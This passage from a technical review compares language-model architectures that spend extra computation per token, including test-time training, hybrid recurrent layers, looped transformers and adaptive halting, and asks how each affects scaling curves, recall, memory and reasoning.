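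Lee and colleagues also point out that the comparison doesn't hold memory equal. They estimate that the adjustable weights of the 3-billion-parameter model take up 1.3 gigabytes for each text, on top of 2.5 gigabytes of keys and values at 8,000 tokens, which is about 1.5 times the memory full attention needs at that length. At 128,000 tokens, full attention would need about 40 gigabytes, while TTT-E2E would still need 3.8.

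Exact recall is much worse. In one test, the models had to find a passkey hidden in a long text. The table compares their accuracy with the share of the text that fits inside the 8,000-token window.

| Length of text | Share inside the window | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
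| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

TTT-E2E's accuracy almost exactly matches the share of the text that fits in its attention window, which suggests that it finds the passkey only when the passkey is still in that window. One small step toward better next-token prediction probably stores what helps with later text, such as names, style and subject, but very little of a random code. The counting limit doesn't explain the failures, because the adjustable weights hold about 11 billion bits, thousands of times more than any text of 128,000 tokens.

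The other drawback is training speed. Training requires differentiating through the updates, which made it 3.4 times slower than training with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most training takes place. At 128,000 tokens, it was 1.2 times faster. A custom attention program or starting from an ordinary trained transformer might reduce the slowdown.

### Neural memories and newer methods

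An older family of methods gives each layer its own learning task. As the model reads, a small network g inside the layer learns to return each token's value v from its key k by reducing the squared error ‖g(k) − v‖². If g is a single matrix, this rule becomes DeltaNet, so the recurrent layers described above are a simple form of test-time training.

*Titans* (2025) uses a deeper network for this memory and places it beside attention with a limited window. The third component is a set of trained parameters that don't depend on the text and hold knowledge about the task. Titans has three variants, in which the memory supplies extra context to the attention, acts as a separate layer, or runs in parallel with the attention, with a gate combining the two outputs. *Nested Learning* (2025) builds on Titans with a design called Hope. Hope has a small memory that generates its own keys and, as *VisionHOPE*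 (2026) explains, its own learning and retention rates. It also has a series of larger memory blocks that update at different frequencies, so the slow blocks can retain information for longer.

Tandon and colleagues compared their method, TTT-E2E, with a design from this family that learns to match keys to values, but not with Titans or Hope. With 760 million parameters and 8,000 tokens of context, the key-value design lowered the loss by 0.009 nats relative to plain attention, while TTT-E2E lowered it by 0.022. At 3 billion parameters, the key-value design also fell behind full attention on long texts.

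Updating the model after every token instead of every thousand would use new information sooner, but it would prevent parallel training because each prediction would depend on the previous update. *GradLev* (2026) avoids this dependency by training a second network alongside the first and discarding it once training ends. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) derives a formula that processes a whole batch at once and reaches the same state as token-by-token updates. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the method matched earlier ones on language modelling and found passkeys with over 90 percent accuracy at eight times the training length. Fixed compute per token therefore does not always lead to recall as poor as TTT-E2E's, although finding a single passkey is an easy test of capacity.

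Other methods add test-time updates to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) continued training a model for about 35 billion tokens, with and without these updates, and the version with updates scored better on RULER. The gains also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The existing models used in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) all have full attention, so the cost per token still grows with context length. Tests on several finished models show that a method transfers, but they can't measure how its benefit changes with training compute.

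Lee and colleagues' "sleep" method is the clearest case of loss falling more steeply as context grows, but it doesn't keep the cost per token fixed either. After every 256 tokens, the model makes one or three extra passes over them and revises their stored keys and values. Its lead over an ordinary transformer widened as the text grew. On new computer code, a 1.2-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary model's loss at 16,000 tokens with 2.1 times less context when it made one extra pass, and 2.4 times less when it made three. A 600-million-parameter model showed the same trend over shorter texts.

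However, three extra passes take about four times the training compute. Lee and colleagues note that larger models also learn faster from context, so an ordinary model trained with that much compute might have done equally well. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes an earlier version that uses the extra passes to write text into a recurrent state before discarding the text. This does limit the compute per token, but the tests were mostly on artificial tasks.

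### Loss against training compute

Merrill and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether such designs steepen the training curve. They trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula to each design separately, the exponents, α and β, were statistically indistinguishable. When they held both exponents at 0.22 for all three designs, the hybrid had a lower data coefficient, B, than the transformer (83.7 compared with 94.9). That difference alone means the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as much training data as the hybrid at every scale.

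The 7-billion-parameter models support this estimate. Olmo Hybrid needed 35 percent fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, a factor of about 1.5. The fitted law predicted Olmo Hybrid's final loss to within 0.3 percent.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's compute savings will grow with scale. The projection uses the separate fits, which give a combined compute exponent γ of 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.115 for the transformer. The hybrid's lower exponent can't produce growing savings, so the growth must come from its lower fitted floor, but the study found no conclusive difference between the floors. At 10^22 FLOPs, the projected advantage is 0.042 nats, with a 95 percent interval from an advantage of 0.14 to a disadvantage of 0.06.

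Other studies disagree on whether hybrids have even a constant advantage. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted curves of loss against compute and found hybrids consistently ahead of full attention, including one with seven linear layers for every attention layer at high budgets. But *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* found that the fitted curves for ordinary loss nearly coincided at 480 million parameters. On tokens that depend on distant text, the designs differed widely early in training, but the gaps shrank as it continued. Different recurrent layers and training recipes may explain the disagreement, but neither study found a steeper slope.

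Tandon and colleagues tested TTT-E2E at model sizes from 125 million to 3 billion parameters, and separately trained the 760-million-parameter model on up to five times the usual amount of data. TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention shrank as compute grew, then levelled off at about 760 million parameters or 48 billion tokens. It still declined slightly with model size, but the team expects this decline to disappear in larger models. Gated DeltaNet followed the same pattern. On this evidence, the advantage over full attention at best stays constant as training compute grows.

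Larger reported gains are hard to attribute to attention alone. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 converts compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure also reflects changes to the experts, the connections between layers, the data and the training recipe.

### Carrying a state between sessions

In these experiments, the state resets with each new text. A developer could save it at the end of a session and reload it later, but that alone wouldn't make it useful.

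One obstacle is duration. TTT-E2E's outer loop prepares the starting weights for at most 128 updates, enough for 128,000 tokens. An assistant that read 100,000 tokens a day would make about 36,000 updates in a year. The unchanging feed-forward steps would protect what it learned in training, but nothing would stop later sessions from overwriting what it learned in earlier ones. Recurrent states also lose earlier information. If α averages 0.999, an entry keeps 37 percent of its strength after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000. Small numerical errors can also build up over long streams, although *KDA+* (2026) offers an erasure rule that prevents the state from amplifying them.

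Hope's slow memory blocks are one possible remedy, but the outer loop would also have to train on sequences that span many sessions, with unrelated material in between and later questions that depend on the earlier sessions. Otherwise, training would not reward retaining information for that long.

The system would also need to choose what to learn from. Tandon and colleagues suggest training on a filtered or rephrased version of the text, or on a review of earlier batches. For questions about a single long document, *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) finds that selecting the right passages is key to making the updates work. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) trains the model on its own attempts at a problem before it writes a final solution. Both 2026 papers adapt the model to one input, so neither tests whether the model retains what it learns.

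Storage is also a problem, because the small TTT-E2E model has 1.3 gigabytes of adjusted weights per user, and a server that handles many users at once has to load a separate set for each. These weights work only with the model that produced them, so an upgrade would make them useless, whereas a new model can still use written records. A persistent state would need such records anyway for names, numbers and passwords.

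A convincing test would plot a model's loss or success rate in its latest session against the number of related sessions before it. It would compare a model that keeps its saved state with one that starts fresh, and with one that starts fresh but can search a transcript of the earlier sessions at equal compute.

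## What does running the same layers several times buy?

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times per token, which adds depth and computation but no parameters. The Universal Transformer used this idea in 2018, and Huginn and Ouro scaled it to billions of parameters in 2025. The effect of looping on returns to scale depends mainly on how much repeating a layer improves the model compared with adding a new one.

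### Inside the loop

Most recent designs have three parts. A few opening layers, the prelude, turn the text into an initial representation, e. A shared block of layers then runs r times and revises a state, h, on each pass. A few closing layers, the coda, turn the final state into a prediction.

Before each pass, the model mixes e back into the state so that information about the text isn't lost. A common method joins the two lists of numbers end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, which returns a list of the original length. Schwethelm and colleagues tested this step on a small model with four passes. Its loss was 2.79 nats with the learned matrix and 2.80 nats when the model added e to the state instead. When e entered only at the start, the loss was 7.40 nats, so the model had learned very little.

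During training, the error signal travels backward through every pass, and the shared weights receive the sum of the corrections. Training a block that runs r times takes as much arithmetic as training r separate blocks. To reduce this, many developers use truncated backpropagation, which sends the error back through only the last few passes.

Huginn, from Jonas Geiping's team, has the three-part design. In training, the team drew the number of passes at random, partly so that users could vary it later, and truncated the backward step. Ouro, from Rui-Jie Zhu's team, loops all its layers and has a trained gate that can stop the loop early. Both models have roughly 3 billion parameters and were trained on around a trillion tokens or more. They often matched much larger ordinary models on benchmarks. But as Schwethelm and colleagues point out, each extra pass also multiplied the training compute,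 so these results show a saving in parameters but not in compute.

### Why training was unstable

Loops are hard to train because small effects compound. If each pass makes the state 1.5 times larger, it is 26 times larger after 8 passes and 657 times larger after 16. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced the failures of earlier looped models to this kind of growth. They write one pass as

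h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)

The matrix A sets how much of the old state carries over, B sets how much of the input enters, and R is what the attention and feed-forward steps contribute. Without R, this is a standard system from control theory. Its stability depends on the spectral radius of A, the long-run factor by which each multiplication by A stretches a state. If the radius is below 1, the old state fades and the total stays bounded, but if it is above 1, the state grows without limit.

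Earlier designs didn't keep the radius below 1. Adding e to the state makes A the identity matrix, whose radius is exactly 1, while the learned matrix leaves A unrestricted. In the team's experiments, the learned radius was 1 or more in the runs that failed and stayed below 1 in those that succeeded.

Parcae, the team's own design, prevents this growth. A is diagonal, and each diagonal entry has the form exp(−Δe^a), where a is a learned number and Δ is a learned positive step size. Because Δe^a is always positive, each of these entries lies between 0 and 1. The team also rescales the input before injecting it, which prevents sudden jumps in loss late in training. In addition, they draw a separate number of passes for each text in a batch.

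An unmodified looped model trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, and a version with extra rescaling inside the loop trained successfully at only the lowest two. Parcae succeeded at all five, the highest of which was five times the lowest. The mathematical argument for stability covers only the linear part of the loop, so the evidence that the full model is stable comes from these runs.

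### How much a repeated layer is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured the value of a repeated layer by comparing models of equal depth. In their main experiment, every model applies 20 layers to each token. The ordinary model has 20 distinct layers. The looped models have two opening layers, two closing layers and a shared block between them that runs two, four or eight times to make up the other 16. At a given width, all the models need nearly the same compute per token and differ mainly in how many distinct parameters they have.

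The team trained models of various widths at six compute budgets and fitted all 116 runs with one formula:

L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(-α) + B D^(-β)

This is the Chinchilla law with a new expression in place of N. N_once is the number of parameters that each token uses once, and N_rec is the number in the shared block. The expression in brackets is the effective parameter count, the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same data. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would help as much as adding a new one, and if φ were 0, it would not help at all.

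The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore worth about 1.9 distinct blocks (4^0.46), but takes the compute of four. Models with 18 or 24 layers of computation gave nearly the same φ.

At a width of 640, for example, each layer has 12 × 640², or 4.9 million, parameters. The four layers outside the loop together have 19.7 million. With r = 4, the shared block also has four layers and, with the injection matrix, 20.5 million parameters. The model stores 40 million parameters in total, but its effective parameter count is 19.7 + 1.89 × 20.5, or about 58 million. Training it takes as much compute per token as training the ordinary 98-million-parameter model.

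| Passes | Layers in shared block | Stored parameters | Effective parameters | Extra loss at equal training compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 98 million | 98 million | – |
| 2 | 8 | 60 million | 75 million | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 million | 58 million | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 30 million | 47 million | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The parameter counts in the table are for a width of 640. The last column compares each design at its own best width, across the six budgets.

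### What this means for the slope

Widening these models increases N_once and N_rec in the same proportion, so for a given r, the effective parameter count is a constant fraction, g, of the parameters in an ordinary model that uses the same compute per token. With four passes, g is 58/98, or about 0.59. Under the scaling law, a looped model trained with compute C reaches the loss of an ordinary model trained with gC. The four-pass model needs about 1.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss at every scale, so looping raises the coefficient and leaves the exponent unchanged.

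A developer could instead increase r as the budget grows, but with φ below 1 this makes the curve shallower. A model that loops all its layers has r^φ N effective parameters and takes 6rND FLOPs to train, so it performs like an ordinary model trained with r^(φ−1) times as much compute. If r doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, the exponent would fall by 16 percent. Only a φ above 1 would raise the exponent, and Schwethelm and colleagues never observed one.

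The measured loss gaps mostly fit this account. If the exponents are equal, the gap in nats should shrink in proportion to the reducible loss, or by about 40 percent from the smallest budget to the largest, according to the fitted constants. With four passes, the gap fell from about 0.08 nats to 0.05.

At about 20 times the largest of those budgets, however, the gap was 0.061 nats, while the formula implies a gap nearer 0.04. This result comes from one pair of models of equal width, both trained on 47 billion tokens. One pair can't establish that the gap has stopped shrinking, but if it has, looping wastes a larger share of the compute as models grow, and the looped curve has a lower exponent or a higher floor. The team fitted φ separately to the lower and upper halves of the main budgets and got 0.44 and 0.49, which suggests a slight improvement with scale.

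*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) also found a growing deficit. It compared a 16-layer mixture of experts that runs twice with a 32-layer one that runs once, at equal training compute. As the training data grew 16-fold, the looped model's deficit in loss rose from 0.006 to 0.012 bits per byte of text. The formula with φ predicts no change, because its term for the loss from too few parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. One possible explanation is that more data contains more to store, and the looped model reaches its capacity first.

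### Better loops

The value of φ depends on how developers build and train the loop. When Schwethelm and colleagues sent the error back through only half of the passes, training took about 30 percent less compute per token, so each budget covered more text and the loss fell. But φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38 in a comparison limited to the four smaller budgets, probably because the early passes receive a weaker training signal. At 0.38, the 40-million-parameter model in the example would act like one of 54 million instead of 58 million. The best model at each budget is wider to make up for the weaker loop, so it takes more compute to run.

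With hyperconnections, the model carries two parallel versions of its state between passes and learns how to mix them. This had the opposite effect, raising φ to 0.65, which would make the same model act like one with about 68 million parameters. At some budgets, models with two passes matched or beat the ordinary model. The comparison may favor looping somewhat, because the ordinary model had no hyperconnections, even though they can also go between ordinary layers.

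The deficit with two passes may be almost entirely avoidable. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models at three compute budgets, each at the size and amount of data that minimized its loss. The looped models had 27 to 32 percent fewer parameters, and their loss was 0.001 to 0.008 nats higher. Schwethelm and colleagues had found a gap of 0.03 nats or more. At the budget of about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, a looped model given 8 percent more compute had a loss 0.007 nats lower than the ordinary model's.

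Huang and colleagues used the second pass differently. Their model runs its layers twice for each token and feeds the final state into the computation for the next token, so a chain of processing can continue through the whole text. At equal training compute, it did worse than an ordinary model twice as deep, but the gap shrank from 0.014 to 0.001 bits per byte as compute grew eightfold. The compute count favours the new design because it leaves out an initial pass over the text.

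Reusing layers may not be what makes the curve look steeper. When the team added the same connection between tokens to the model with twice as many distinct layers, that deeper model stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte as the data grew eightfold. The connection between tokens therefore seems to account for more of the improvement than the repeated layers do.

### When parameters are scarce

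Looping looks much better when the compared models have the same number of parameters. Prairie and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and Parcae models of equal size on equal amounts of data. The Parcae models ran the middle third of their layers about eight times. At 770 million parameters, Parcae scored 25.1 on Core, an average over many language benchmarks, compared with 22.4 for the ordinary model. Parcae's score nearly equals the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters.

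Counting training compute reverses this conclusion. Running a third of the layers eight times, and backpropagating through only four of those passes, takes about 2.4 times as much training compute per token as an ordinary model of the same size. The 770-million-parameter Parcae model therefore takes more compute per token to train than the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model. The gain from looping also shrank with size, from 0.12 nats at 140 million parameters to 0.05 at 1.3 billion. Assuming an irreducible loss of about 1.6 nats, the gain shrank faster than the reducible loss.

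Prairie and colleagues also asked how to divide a compute budget C between more passes and more data for a fixed parameter count. The best number of passes grew as C^0.40 and the best number of tokens as C^0.78, so with ten times the compute it was best to use about 2.5 times as many passes and 6 times as many tokens. The two exponents add up to more than 1 because doubling the passes less than doubles the compute.

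At larger budgets, the best looped model clearly beat a single-pass model with the same parameters and the same compute. A single-pass model of fixed size can use extra compute only to train on more text, and eventually its size limits its performance. Looping relaxes that limit. But a developer who can also choose the model's size has a better option than looping, as the results at 6.4 × 10^19 FLOPs show.

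| Parameters | Passes | Core | Core-Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| 140 million | 10 | 16.2 | 11.0 |
| 370 million | 1 | 18.1 | 12.1 |
| 370 million | 6 | 18.1 | 11.6 |

Ten passes improved the small model, but a larger model with one pass did better for the same compute. Looping the larger model did not help at this budget. At twice the budget, six passes raised its Core score from 18.1 to 20.1. This fits the general pattern that looping helps once a model has more compute than its size can use well.

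Saving parameters doesn't necessarily make a model easier to run. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated that a model of about 1.1 billion parameters that runs a 16-layer block eight times needs 6.4 times as much arithmetic per token as the ordinary model. Each pass also stores its own keys and values, so an 80-gigabyte accelerator can handle only 16 texts of 4,000 tokens at once, compared with 105 for the ordinary model. When the block is cut to two layers to match the ordinary model's depth, the weights take up 0.98 gigabytes instead of the ordinary model's 2.55. The arithmetic and the stored keys and values are about the same as the ordinary model's, but the loss is higher.

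### Looping a mixture of experts

A dense looped model applies the same weights on every pass, but in a looped mixture of experts the router can send a token to different experts each time, so repeating a layer can apply parameters that the token has not yet used. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) measured this effect at Meta in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*. They trained models with 0.3 to 1 billion active parameters, up to 16 times as many experts as a token uses, and one to eight passes, on 100 billion to 500 billion tokens.

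Their law replaces r^φ with a gain that levels off:

N_eff = N + κ₁ N_loop (1 − e^(−(r−1)/κ₂))

N is the number of active parameters and N_loop is the number in the shared block. With one pass, N_eff equals N. As the number of passes r grows, N_eff approaches a ceiling of N + κ₁ N_loop, and κ₂ sets how many passes it takes to get close. The team fitted dense models with up to eight passes, then predicted the loss with 16 passes. The typical error was 0.009 with this formula and 0.031 with a power of r. Schwethelm and colleagues had presented their power law as an approximation for small numbers of passes.

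In the law for mixtures, κ₁ and κ₂ both increase as the share of active parameters falls. A sparser model therefore has a higher ceiling and takes more passes to reach it. But any real mixture still has a ceiling. Near it, an extra pass uses compute and adds almost nothing, so increasing r with the budget can't raise the exponent indefinitely.

The best design depends on how much memory is available. For a budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOPs and 3 gigabytes for the weights, the law predicts that the best model has 1 billion active parameters, an eightfold expansion in experts and two passes. With 10 gigabytes, the best model has 1.6 billion active parameters, a sixteenfold expansion and a single pass. On this evidence, looping mainly helps when memory is limited, and a frontier developer with enough memory for more experts would gain more from adding them.

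Mixtures of experts also allow a stricter comparison, because extra experts can replace the parameters lost to sharing without adding compute. *SMELT* (2026) matches looped and ordinary mixtures on compute per token, total parameters and stored keys and values, and fits a separate scaling law to each design. It criticizes most earlier studies for matching only parameters. Chen and colleagues cite it as a case where looping with two passes improves a mixture of experts. If extra experts can offset the loss of distinct layers, φ for dense models may understate how much looping can help sparse ones.

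### What passes between the loops

Most looped models carry a single state from one pass to the next, so later passes can't directly access the intermediate results of earlier ones. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets attention read stored keys and values from earlier passes as well.

In one version, each pass starts again from the original token and reads the previous pass's output only for earlier tokens. Because no token depends on its own previous pass, the model can process each new token once during inference, using the stored results for the text before it. In a test on short passages, this shortcut changed the loss by less than 0.002 nats compared with running both passes.

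The team's main design, U-MoLT, loops only the first half of its layers and uses the second half to make predictions. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 64 further steps, a small version took 997 milliseconds, compared with 1,001 for an ordinary model. The design therefore avoids the extra running time of most looped models.

Training still takes a lot of compute. After 400 billion tokens, U-MoLT had a lower loss than ordinary models at all three sizes the team tested. With 700 million parameters, it matched the ordinary model's final loss after only 233 billion tokens, about 42 percent fewer. But two passes roughly double the training compute per token, so it had already used about 16 percent more compute than the ordinary model's full run. A run planned to end there might have done better, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss.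 *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports efficiency in both tokens and FLOPs, so readers can distinguish savings in data from savings in compute.

The 1.5-billion-parameter ordinary model gives another matched-compute comparison, since it takes about as much training compute per token as the 700-million-parameter U-MoLT.

| Model, after 400 billion tokens | Approximate relative training compute | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
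|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 700 million | 1 | 15.64 | 56.6% |
| U-MoLT, 700 million | 2 | 14.86 | 59.1% |
| Ordinary, 1.5 billion | 2 | 13.86 | 61.2% |

U-MoLT improved perplexity by a bit less than half as much as doubling the parameters did. It is still the better choice for a developer who cares more about the compute needed to run a model than to train it, because the larger model uses twice as much compute per token.

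U-MoLT's perplexity was about 5 percent lower than the ordinary model's at both 700 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Two sizes aren't enough to establish how this advantage changes with size, and Zhu and colleagues say the effect of larger models and training budgets remains an open question.

### Reasoning and recall

Average loss may understate the value of looping for some tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models had higher loss and recalled fewer facts but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning.

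Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern at a much larger scale. They compared a looped mixture-of-experts model, which had 0.3 billion active and 1.3 billion total parameters, to an ordinary one about twice its size. Each took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs to train. The table gives the looped model's scores with four passes.

| Test | Looped, smaller | Ordinary, larger |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning problems | 31.5 | 29.8 |
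| GSM8K, school mathematics | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 27.1 | 39.8 |

A likely explanation is that running the same layers again gives a model more steps for reasoning but no more parameters, and each unrelated fact takes up some of those parameters. A chain of reasoning often repeats one kind of operation. To find x when x = y, y = z and z = 5, a model has to look up one variable after another. A looped model can learn the lookup once and apply it on every pass, while an ordinary model has to learn it in several different layers.

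The Meta comparison doesn't isolate this effect. The smaller model saw about 3 trillion tokens and the larger one about 6 trillion, so the smaller model also had fewer chances to learn facts. With four passes, the smaller model used 1.5 times as much compute to answer as the larger one, which may have helped its reasoning.

Schwethelm and colleagues' more controlled experiment supports only part of the explanation. At the largest scale they tested, the looped and ordinary models differed most on factual recall. When they fitted φ to groups of tasks, they got 0.58 for factual recall and 0.71 for questions about a supplied passage, so sharing layers does less harm when the answer is in the prompt. On mathematics and variable lookups, the designs differed no more than repeated runs of the same design did. These models may have been too small to reason well. The looped models were also no deeper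 than the ordinary ones, so the experiment could show whether repeated layers reason as well as distinct ones, but not whether extra passes improve reasoning.

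## Does it help to spend more computation on harder problems?

Most of the looped models compared so far run the same number of passes on every token, so copying a name from the previous sentence takes as much computation as finishing a difficult calculation. A model could instead run extra passes, or write out extra intermediate steps, only where a problem needs them. How much this helps depends on whether hard problems require more sequential steps and how well a model can identify the hard problems.

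### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Suppose a text describes a long series of swaps among five cups, and the task is to work out where each cup ended up. Following the swaps one by one takes one step per swap. A transformer with 32 layers processes all the tokens in parallel, but it has only 32 sequential steps before it answers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of components that grows no faster than a power of the length. Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in this class. Tracking the cups, solving systems of linear equations, and deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network are probably all outside it. Most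 complexity theorists believe this, but no one has proved it. According to a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

The limit applies only as inputs grow without bound, so a fixed model can still track the cups up to some length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how that length depends on the model's depth. Their method merges each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, which a model can work out without knowing where the cups started. One round of merging turns n swaps into n/2 rearrangements, the next leaves n/4, and ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 swaps. A looped transformer can use the same block of layers for every round, so its depth has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length.

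The same doubling works for networks. If one path of at most four links leads from A to B and another leads from B to C, a path of at most eight links leads from A to C. Each loop doubles the maximum length of the paths the model can identify.

Without looping, the construction needs 4 log₂ n + 5 layers to track n swaps and 2 log₂ n + 18 layers for a network of n points, with each logarithm rounded up. A 32-layer model is therefore deep enough for 64 swaps or 128 points, and an 80-layer model for about 260,000 swaps or 2 billion points. Merrill and Sabharwal quote somewhat longer series of swaps because they don't round the logarithms up. For networks, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is 2 million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2 billion.

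Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track five objects through up to 1,024 rearrangements, and recorded the longest sequence each model could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. At a fixed width, each doubling of that length took about five more layers, while at a fixed depth of six layers, each doubling of width added only about seven rearrangements. By these fits, a 24-layer model of width 512 can follow about 310 rearrangements, and a six-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to do the same. The results cover a single task and use the best of several training runs for each size, but the pattern matches the theory closely.

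### What written steps add

A chain of thought also gives the model more steps in sequence, because the model reads the tokens it has already written before it produces the next one. It can write down where the cups are after every swap, so it only has to follow one swap at a time. The 2023 paper shows that the number of written steps matters a lot.

| Problem | Fixed depth | About log n loops | About log n written steps | Written steps known to be enough |
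|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking state through n changes | No | Yes | No | Proportional to n |
| Finding whether two points in a network are connected | No | Yes, with blank tokens | No | Proportional to n² |
| Solving linear equations | No | No | No | Some fixed power of n |

Here n is the length of the input, and each "no" depends on conjectures that are widely accepted but unproved. If the number of steps they write out can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

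The large advantage that loops show over written steps in this table is mostly in time, not in arithmetic. For 1,000 swaps, ten loops replace 1,000 written steps, but each loop processes all 1,000 tokens, so the total computation is no smaller. The answer arrives sooner because a computer can process the tokens within a loop in parallel. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes mixtures of the two methods. In its construction, a model that runs L loops per token needs only 1/L as many written tokens and a context window 1/L as long. This reduces memory while keeping the number of passes about the same.

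These theorems idealise transformers in several ways. Attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens, whereas a real softmax spreads some weight over the rest. Numerical precision increases with input length. Each layer can pick out part of the state before rescaling it, which standard designs don't allow. The results on written steps also assume that a token can't attend to itself, and the network construction lets some attention heads look ahead in the text. Zhou and Lu avoid two of these assumptions by using softmax attention and numbers of fixed size, although they specify how the arithmetic rounds. Even then, a theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

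Depth can also grow without any extra work per token. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes feeding the final state for one token into the processing of the next, as in the model by Huang and colleagues. Each token passes through 48 decoder layers, so after t tokens a chain of computation has passed through 48t layers. The decoder must process tokens in order, which gives up much of the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. Zhang writes that gains in reasoning and efficiency have not yet been shown.

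### Ways to vary the effort

In 2016, Alex Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time, which lets a recurrent network learn when to stop computing. After every step, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, and it stops once these numbers add up to nearly 1. Training penalizes each step to discourage unnecessary computation. The Universal Transformer later applied the idea to each token separately.

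PonderNet (2021) turned the stopping numbers into probabilities, and Ouro's exit gate works in much the same way. If e_t is the probability of stopping after loop t, given that the model hasn't stopped before, then the overall probability of stopping there is

q_t = e_t (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_(t−1))

With e_1 = 0.1, e_2 = 0.5 and e_3 = 0.6, the model stops after the first three loops with probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.27, and the remaining 0.18 goes to the fourth and last loop. In use, the model stops once the running total of these probabilities passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after two loops for this token, since 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. Ouro's developers trained the gate together with the model, then refined it to predict whether another loop would lower the loss.

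Other designs assign the work in advance. In Mixture-of-Depths (2024), a router scores the tokens at a layer. A fixed number of top-scoring tokens go through the layer, and the rest skip it. Because this number is fixed, the total computation is known beforehand, which suits the hardware. In Mixture-of-Recursions (2025), a router sets how many times each token passes through a shared block.

Stopping early is awkward in a transformer because later tokens attend to the keys and values from every loop, and a token that stopped after two loops has none for the third. Saving computation therefore takes special software. Pagadala (2026) found in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* that Ouro's released code runs all four loops on every token and then uses the gate to choose which loop's output to read, so the gate saves no computation.

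Chains of thought need no such mechanism. Generating each token takes another pass through the model, so the model can spend more computation on a hard question by writing a longer answer.

### What a perfect allocator would save

Suppose that 80 percent of tokens need 2 loops, 15 percent need 8 and 5 percent need 32. A model that gave each token exactly what it needed would average

0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 32 = 4.4 loops

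compared with 32 for a model that treats every token as if it were the hardest. The saving is a factor of about 7.

If these proportions are the same for small and large models, the saving is the same too, so it lowers the coefficient of the curve but does not change the exponent. The saving would grow only if the spread of difficulty widened with scale. Suppose a larger model were used on problems where the hardest 5 percent of tokens needed 128 loops, while the others needed no more than before. The average would rise to 9.2 loops and the saving to a factor of 14. However, no allocator can save more than a factor of 20 as long as 5 percent of tokens need the maximum number of loops.

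The factor of 7 also overstates the allocator's benefit. Running 8 loops on every token would already be enough for 95 percent of them, and compared with that model the allocator saves less than half the loops. Mistakes would reduce the savings further. If the allocator gave 32 loops to one in ten of the easy tokens, the average would rise from 4.4 to 6.8. A halting rule added after training also saves compute only at inference.

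### How well halting tracks difficulty

Learned gates can give harder problems more computation when difficulty is easy to define. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. The gates used more loops on longer expressions, but a much simpler rule did better. For this rule, they trained models without a gate, using fixed weights on the loss at each loop, and stopped them when the leading answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up. In one set-up, the rule needed 1.4 loops on average to reach 95 percent accuracy, compared with 2.8 for the best simple gate and 3.6 for a more complex one.

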